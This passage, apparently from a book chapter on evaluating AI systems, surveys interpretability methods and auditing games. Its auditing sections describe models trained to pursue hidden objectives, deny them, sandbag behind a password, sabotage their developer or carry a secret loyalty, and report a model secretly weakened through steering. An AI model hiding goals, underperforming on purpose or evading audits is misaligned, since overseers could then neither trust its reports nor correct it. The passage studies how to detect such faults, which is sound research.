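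The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. Individual volunteers, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they didn't answer each question 16 times. A perfect score wouldn't prove much either. Even if a model made no mistakes in all 3,264 attempts, and the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would only put its failure rate on such questions below about 1 in 1,100.

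Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and more computation did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the stricter measure rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on visual ones.

People and models also did poorly on different tasks. Volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks. A hospital that tests a system on the cases its own doctors find hardest could easily miss the cases the system gets wrong.

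## Examining the inside of models

Even after long testing, people can't be sure how a model will handle a new input. Someone who knew how the model reached its answers might be able to predict which questions it would get wrong. Researchers look for this knowledge in a field called interpretability. Some of its methods show only which part of an input mattered, while others can show that a particular internal step produced the answer.

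### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that influenced a prediction, usually as a heat map over a photograph. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as training does, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the photograph and S is the network's score for one class, such as "cow". If a photograph has only two pixels and the network computes the score 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the map is (3, 0.1), so a small change in brightness at the first pixel affects the score thirty times as much as the same change at the second. For the classifiers that relied on grass, the map should have its largest values on the grass.

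Plain gradient maps look noisy, so researchers invented variants that give cleaner pictures. One variant, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such pictures depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until the network retained nothing from its training. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, another popular method, did change.

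In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and trained a network to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of each digit as relevant, even though the digit's shape now had nothing to do with its label. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, think researchers were slow to notice such problems partly because the maps showed them what they expected to see. They add that some of these methods help people complete tasks faster or better.

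*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the sanity check depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. It highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful. The test also can't prove that a method's maps are right, because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph would look like.

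### Probes

A probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains some piece of information. Researchers run the network on examples with and without a property, record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers h, and train a small classifier on those lists:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

The probe learns the weights w, and p is its estimate of the probability that the property is present. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the layer must contain information about it.

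Probes often do very well. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of detecting 500 concepts in each of four layers, two from each of two small Gemma models from Google. Given one text with the concept and one without, a probe gave the higher score to the right text about 94% of the time. (This measure is called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.)

But a network can contain information that it never uses. The early layers of an animal classifier record how bright a photograph is, so a probe could probably tell whether someone took it at dusk, even if dusk has no effect on the classifier's answer. Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model write about the concept by adding w, the direction their probe had found, to the model's activity. They scored the results from 0 to 2. Adding w averaged 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged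 0.894.

Despite that result, the model may still use the information, because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the one the model uses to represent it. Suppose one neuron carries a signal plus some noise, s + n, and a second carries only the noise, n. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers s exactly, so its direction is w = (1, −1). But the signal affects only the first neuron, so adding w to the activity would also change a neuron unrelated to the concept.

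A probe can also learn a coincidental pattern, as the cow classifiers did. In a small pilot on a Gemma model, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* found that a probe's accuracy fell to chance on questions unlike those in its training data, while predictions based on the model's outward behaviour held up.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. To discover others, researchers first tried reading neurons one at a time. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic found a few neurons with clear meanings, but that most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons.

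For example, two neurons can represent three concepts in superposition if the concepts correspond to the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activity is (2, 0). The dot products of this activity with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies the concept. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

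A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this assumption to untangle the activity. It is a small separate network that rewrites a list of activity x as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it as

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights the SAE learns, and σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

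‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error in the reconstructed activity. In the second, ‖z‖₀ counts the nonzero features, and λ sets the penalty for each. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei describes features for more abstract ideas, such as "genres of music that express discontent", and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. There are too many features for people to label, so another language model usually reads the passages where a feature is active and writes a short description. The description is a guess and may leave out other things the feature responds to.

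An SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Researchers can't run the same check on real models, because the true features are unknown. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose have also found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, which makes it doubtful that an SAE will produce a definitive list of a model's concepts.

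### Changing a feature and tracing a computation

Researchers can test a feature by changing it and watching what the model does. They set the feature to a chosen value α, leave the others alone, and pass the altered activity to the rest of the network. Jørgensen and Hansen also add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the whole change comes to

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

Here z_f is the feature's original value and d_f is the pattern of activity it stands for. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature in one of its models, a technique called steering, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. This result shows that the feature *can* cause the model to mention the bridge, which a probe could not have shown. It does not show that the model ordinarily uses that feature whenever it mentions the bridge.

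In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the connections between features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out which ones it uses for a particular answer. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons in part of each layer. For any prompt, they could calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of the others. They removed the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings, which left a diagram small enough to read.

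When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorised connection between the two cities. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by altering the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it output answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because swapping the state features would not be expected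 to produce California's capital if the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin".

The method can also produce results that its users did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write rhyming verse one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line of a couplet began, and changing those features at that point changed the line's last word. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

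These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model also uses the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. The way the researchers alter the model in their experiments guarantees some agreement with the diagram, so they give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. A method that works a quarter of the time could still help an accident investigator, but an inspector who has to approve a whole system would also need to know about the other three-quarters.

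### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on one task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying). Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts that included new jailbreaks and new kinds of innocent request.

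An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had predicted the opposite because they expected a few meaningful features to be less prone to coincidences. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity also did worse, by up to 0.048, so the SAE had discarded relevant information.

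The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the training data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the two training sets very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this flaw before the comparison, which helped the probe too. They kept SAEs as a tool for this kind of debugging but gave basic research on them a lower priority.

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disputed what the experiment had tested. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe at this task, because nothing guarantees that a detector will work better on new examples just because it uses few concepts. Marks also pointed out that a probe used only as a detector explains nothing, so when it wins, people learn that they didn't need interpretability for that task. Neel Nanda replied that the decision rested on several disappointing results, and that if SAEs were as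 good as people had hoped, finding a use where they clearly win should not be so hard.

Wu and colleagues compared many more methods. For steering, a language model judged whether each text included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero for any of them gives zero. These are averages over the four layers:

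| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
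| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, was far better at detection than the SAE features. Bad labels caused much of that gap, which disappeared when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose features. But the features chosen this way were no better for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this. They matched features in the larger Gemma model with tags that people had put on forum posts, such as "baseball", and picked the best steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's topics, which seem to have been harder, since prompting also scored lower on them. But easier topics alone would not explain why the features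 were now almost as good as prompting at getting the topic into the text. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

### The dispute over an "MRI for AI"

In the 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that researchers would eventually be able to scan a model and have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Amodei bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most problems by 2027. The best argument for the project is that behavioural tests may tell you something about whether a model is deceptive, but you can't rely on them. Amodei wrote that testing a deceptive model this way is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists.

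A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the project in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If someone could, the model probably wouldn't have needed all those weights. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

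Their other argument is based on the field's record. Besides saliency maps and SAEs, they cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on a different collection of text. They also cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla in which researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. Those parts explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

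The argument from compression is a strong objection to a complete explanation, but investigators don't always need one. The NTSB traced a crash to a rudder valve without describing every part of the aircraft. The task is harder for Amodei's scan, which must also give people grounds to believe that a model has no serious fault. A summary that leaves out rare cases can't provide those grounds.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and doesn't try to explain each component. They say it has already made models more honest and more resistant to attack. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want to read and change models' internal activity, but they differ on how much detail is worth pursuing.

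### Internal inspection before release

By late 2026 companies were using these methods to test models before release. In April, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, testers used an SAE to see which features affected the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

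*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another Anthropic method, which describes a language model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model. One turns that activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although it had not said so. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

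Steering has been used in at least one product. According to *Behold Mythos!*, when Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, it used steering and other techniques to make the model less effective at some work on building highly capable AI, without telling the user. A customer who tested the model on such work would have unknowingly measured a deliberately weakened version. Anthropic has since changed the practice.

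Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into parts people can understand. The team now concentrates on monitoring models for bad behaviour that they don't put into words, and on finding the causes of incidents. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

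This partly supports each side of the 2025 dispute. Anthropic has turned away from seeking a complete explanation, which Hendrycks and Hiscott thought unattainable, but it now has more need to look inside its models, as Amodei expected. The successes so far show that inspection can reveal things a model's words don't, but engineers would also need to know how often it misses a problem.

### Models simple enough to read

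Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black-box models and use models they can understand. Rudin reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A model that people can understand is its own explanation. Kim and Doshi-Velez say that one can see such models as the "moral gold standard" for accountability.

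The best-known example comes from research in the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But another model, which consisted of written rules learned from data, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

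The researchers could delete a rule they could read, such as one that treated asthma as protective, but they couldn't tell what else the neural network had learned from the same records, so they decided it was too risky to use. A held-out test wouldn't have exposed the mistake. The patients in it had received the same extra care, so a model that treated asthma as protective would have scored higher.

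Rich Caruana and colleagues later developed models that are more flexible than rules but still readable. In their simplest form, these add up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

risk score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own. Some versions also add terms for pairs of facts. If the asthma term is wrong, the hospital can correct it without changing the others. This largely meets Boiten's demand for parts that people can check separately, though somebody who knows medicine still has to read the curves.

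Such models can often replace deep learning when the data consists of a modest number of meaningful facts, as in credit scoring or many predictions about patients. Amodei cites mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to explain, as a use for which modern AI is too opaque. A lender could often use a readable model instead of waiting for better interpretability. But Kim and Doshi-Velez note that neural networks are far better than other models at recognising images. No single pixel has meaning by itself, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. The same is true of individual words in a legal memo, and nobody has built a readable model that can write one.

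### When an explanation counts as evidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation of a network to describe causes and be open to disproof. An engineer should also ask whether the explanation is worth the effort of producing it. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* says that few studies have carefully compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with standard methods, and that most judge them by indirect measures such as how well they reconstruct a network's activity.

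Suppose researchers study the hospital's summarising model and conclude that it leaves out allergies when a particular feature stays inactive, which tends to happen when the allergy appears in a table. If they are right, they should be able to predict which of several hundred new notes will lose an allergy before they run the model. Forcing the feature on should also restore the missing allergies, and forcing it off should remove allergies from summaries that had included them. The hospital shouldn't rely on an explanation that fails either test.

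The hospital should then compare the explanation with a method that needs less computation, such as a short program that searches the original notes for allergies and checks that each one appears in the summary. If the program catches more omissions, the hospital should use it instead. The Dallas example passes the first two tests, since swapping the features changed the answer as predicted, but it was never meant to compete with a method that needs less computation. DeepMind's probe was itself such a method, and it worked on new jailbreaks, so it makes a good alarm, but nobody tested whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

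A nurse can compare methods by counting the missing allergies each one found, but researchers can't make the same count for hidden deception in a commercial model, because nobody knows how much there is to find. To measure how well an inspection detects such faults, they have to plant the faults themselves.

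## Testing auditors on models with planted faults

In an auditing game, one team trains a known fault into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Enough games show how often an audit method succeeds and, if some of the models are without planted faults, how often it raises a false alarm.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden aim was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Auditors won only if they found the aim behind these habits.

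*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers rebuilt this model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. They trained the copy on invented documents and demonstrations of the behaviour, then trained it not to disclose what it was doing. The copy had 52 of these habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, and all four examined the same model. The teams can't play again because they now know the answer.

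### Automated auditors

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same game many times, with each attempt starting afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three auditing agents. One investigated the model from Marks's game using chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent.

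Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. One commenter noted that the agents had missed models that deliberately did poor research or wrote code to fool tests, which are among the more dangerous faults.

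The investigator depended heavily on the training data. Its interpretability tools helped mainly by leading it to the documents that had taught the model its aim, but a fault that arises naturally may not come from any such documents. Anthropic therefore reran the game in 2026 without the training data. Auditors with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in sentences, won 12–15% of the time. Those without them won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

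### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

An auditor that finds one fault may be poor at finding others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training half the models on 6,000 chats, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown it.

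Many models then confessed to their planted faults when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts. The team rewrote the confessions to remove the revealing parts and trained each model on the edited versions. In half the models it also penalised the original confessions, which brought the rate down to 2% or less.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

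| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
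| Results from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format, where its training against confession may have less effect. Asking it to write the user's message works similarly. The model that favoured people from Anthropic wrote messages from users who said they worked there, so the agent knew what to investigate. With this tool and a helper, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the milder training against confession.

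The agent's success rate varied a great deal with how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from chats and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

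Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent didn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. The agent also sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

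A poor result may reflect one version of a tool rather than the idea behind it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced the honesty-steering tool with a better one and reports success rates of 83–91% on the models trained on documents, compared with 35–39% for the original. Shenoy and colleagues trained several hundred models with known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, an introspection adapter, that makes such models describe what they have learned. An agent with the adapter succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. They report 53% for the next-best tool, though the 58.0% in the table leaves almost no gap. With the adapter, the copy of Marks's model described 16 of the 52 habits but never the aim behind them.

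The auditor's instructions also affect the result. Petri uses one language model (the auditor) to invent a scenario, a second (the target) to act in it and a third to score the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used it in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) to measure how often coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. With one pairing of auditor and target, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when they gave the auditor some real code to draw on. With another, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when they gave the auditor records of the target's earlier benchmark runs. The target in each pairing stayed the same. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditor received only a summary of the benchmark, so it had probably learned more about how to provoke cheating than about that particular target.

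### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so an auditor isn't penalized for suspecting all of them. The UK AI Security Institute included models without planted faults in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The team that made the models trained these two to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

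After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three healthy models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. They were 95% sure that another model, Yew, was sandbagging, but Yew was a small model that the other team had padded with layers that did nothing.

The auditors then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores jumped after it was trained on a single correct answer, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one healthy model but became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, so they judged two of the five models correctly. Training on a correct answer to the test in question restores the full abilities of both sandbaggers, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on the second. It sometimes improves healthy models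 too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

Anthropic did better in an easier auditing game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). It trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two healthy models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but its summary of thousands of transcripts left this evidence out. The healthy models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial ones, which made the saboteurs' average scores look less unusual.

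*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) planted faults in 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Some models underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others predicted an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra could only query each model for predictions. It audited each one three times and found the fault in 69 of 72 runs, nearly always listing it first.

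The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. On eight models with no planted fault, the auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. A hospital that used this auditor would rarely miss a large fault of these kinds, but would need a program to check each report before anyone acted on it. Liu and Yang also wrote a conventional script that found all 24 faults. The script had an advantage because they knew what they had planted, but the language model's prompt also named the three kinds of fault.

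### What each kind of access allows

Companies often let outside auditors query a model but not look inside it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this is not enough, and distinguished four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and study the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token |
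| White-box | Also inspect all the weights and internal activity, calculate gradients and fine-tune the model |
| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

An auditor with black-box access can prove a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of queries can prove there isn't one. With gradients, the auditor can search for harmful inputs that no person would think of, including apparent nonsense. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Outside-the-box access matters most for accountability because it lets the auditor trace a fault to a decision somebody made. Casper and colleagues say developers can limit the risk of leaks by letting auditors run their analyses on the developers' computers without copying the weights.

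*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) rates black-box access more highly and calls it the minimum an audit needs. Outputs show how a system behaves, and the same audit works on models of any design.

The games support some parts of Casper's argument better than others. Access to the training data was important for finding the hidden objective, and being allowed to train the models let auditors expose Cedar. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) shows what queries can miss. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served never detected its planted loyalty to one party, even when they knew what activated it. When they did know whom it served, they detected the loyalty at most 13% of the time.

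The case for inspecting weights and internal activity is weaker so far. Shenoy and colleagues report that the best white-box tool before theirs scored 44% on AuditBench, well below the best black-box tools. In a side test on two of the stroke models, access to the weights hardly improved GPT-6 Astra's description of what the models computed. The AuditBench agent shows that white-box access can hurt in practice if the auditor spends its time on the wrong tool, even though the auditor can still use every black-box method.

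### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit finds no faults, how much safer the model seems depends on how often the method detects faults that are present and how likely a fault was before the audit.

If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, a method that finds 75% of faults and never raises a false alarm will catch 75 of them. The other 925 models pass, including 25 with a fault, so the chance that a passing model is faulty is 25/925, or 2.7%, compared with 10% before the audit. If the method finds only 13% of faults, as Anthropic's single investigator did, 987 models pass and 87 of them are faulty. The chance is then 8.8%, so passing is very little evidence that a model has no serious fault. At 42%, the rate for the pooled investigators, the chance is 6.1%.

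In general, if p is the chance of a fault before the audit, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

False alarms make a clean result less reassuring, because fewer healthy models pass. If the 75% method also flags half of the healthy models, only 475 models pass, and the 25 faulty ones make up 5.3% of them. If it flags healthy and faulty models equally often, a model that passes is as likely to be faulty as one that was never audited.

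The detection rate is uncertain. With the human teams' interval of 19% to 99%, the chance of a fault after a clean audit could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 8%. The starting figure of 10% is only an illustration, and people disagree widely about how likely a given model is to be deceptive. Someone who starts at 50% would still put the chance at 20% after a clean audit by the method with the 75% detection rate.

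Repeating a weak audit may help little, because repeated audits by one method are rarely independent. If they were independent, ten audits that each find 13% of faults would together find 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰). In Liu and Yang's experiment, however, the three runs on each faulty model always agreed. The auditor missed only one fault, and it missed that fault in all three runs. Detection also varies by type of fault. On AuditBench, an agent with only ordinary chat found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one of the easier models it found opposition to AI regulation in just 1 of 16. An average detection rate hides such differences, so a developer who fears a particular fault needs the rate for that kind of fault.

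### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these rates come from deliberately planted faults, which may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity in ways researchers can read, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be more spread out. The auditors of the stroke models also knew which kinds of fault to look for, and nobody can tell an auditor that about a new commercial model.

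Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might write down its reasons where a monitor could read them. Most models with natural faults have also had no special training against confessing them.

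Sometimes a model barely shows the fault planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who doesn't find the behaviour in one of the other six may not have made a mistake.

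Sheshadri and colleagues reply that because nobody knows which way of planting faults comes closest to how faults arise naturally, researchers should use many and distrust a tool that works on only one. Easy games also provide a minimum standard. If an audit can't catch a model that openly sabotages its developer, there is little reason to trust it to catch one that hides its sabotage.

Aircraft inspectors test their instruments on metal samples with cracks of known length, and report the chance of detection for each length instead of a single success rate. Researchers could do the same for models by planting one fault at many strengths. They might find that weaker faults are harder to detect, since the only fault that GPT-6 Astra missed in Liu and Yang's study was the weakest of the eight reversed risk factors.

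Auditors can find faults that nobody planted, but these successes don't give a detection rate. For instance, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders helped researchers discover that some of the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taught it to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

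## Mathematical proof and formal certification

Tests and audits try only some of the inputs a system might receive. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, even if that range is infinite, so it can rule out a fault instead of just making it seem less likely. Researchers can prove useful facts about small neural networks, and AI systems now write proofs about large ordinary programs. Nobody has yet written down precisely what a proof of a language model's good behaviour would have to prove.

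### Local robustness

Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A network f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

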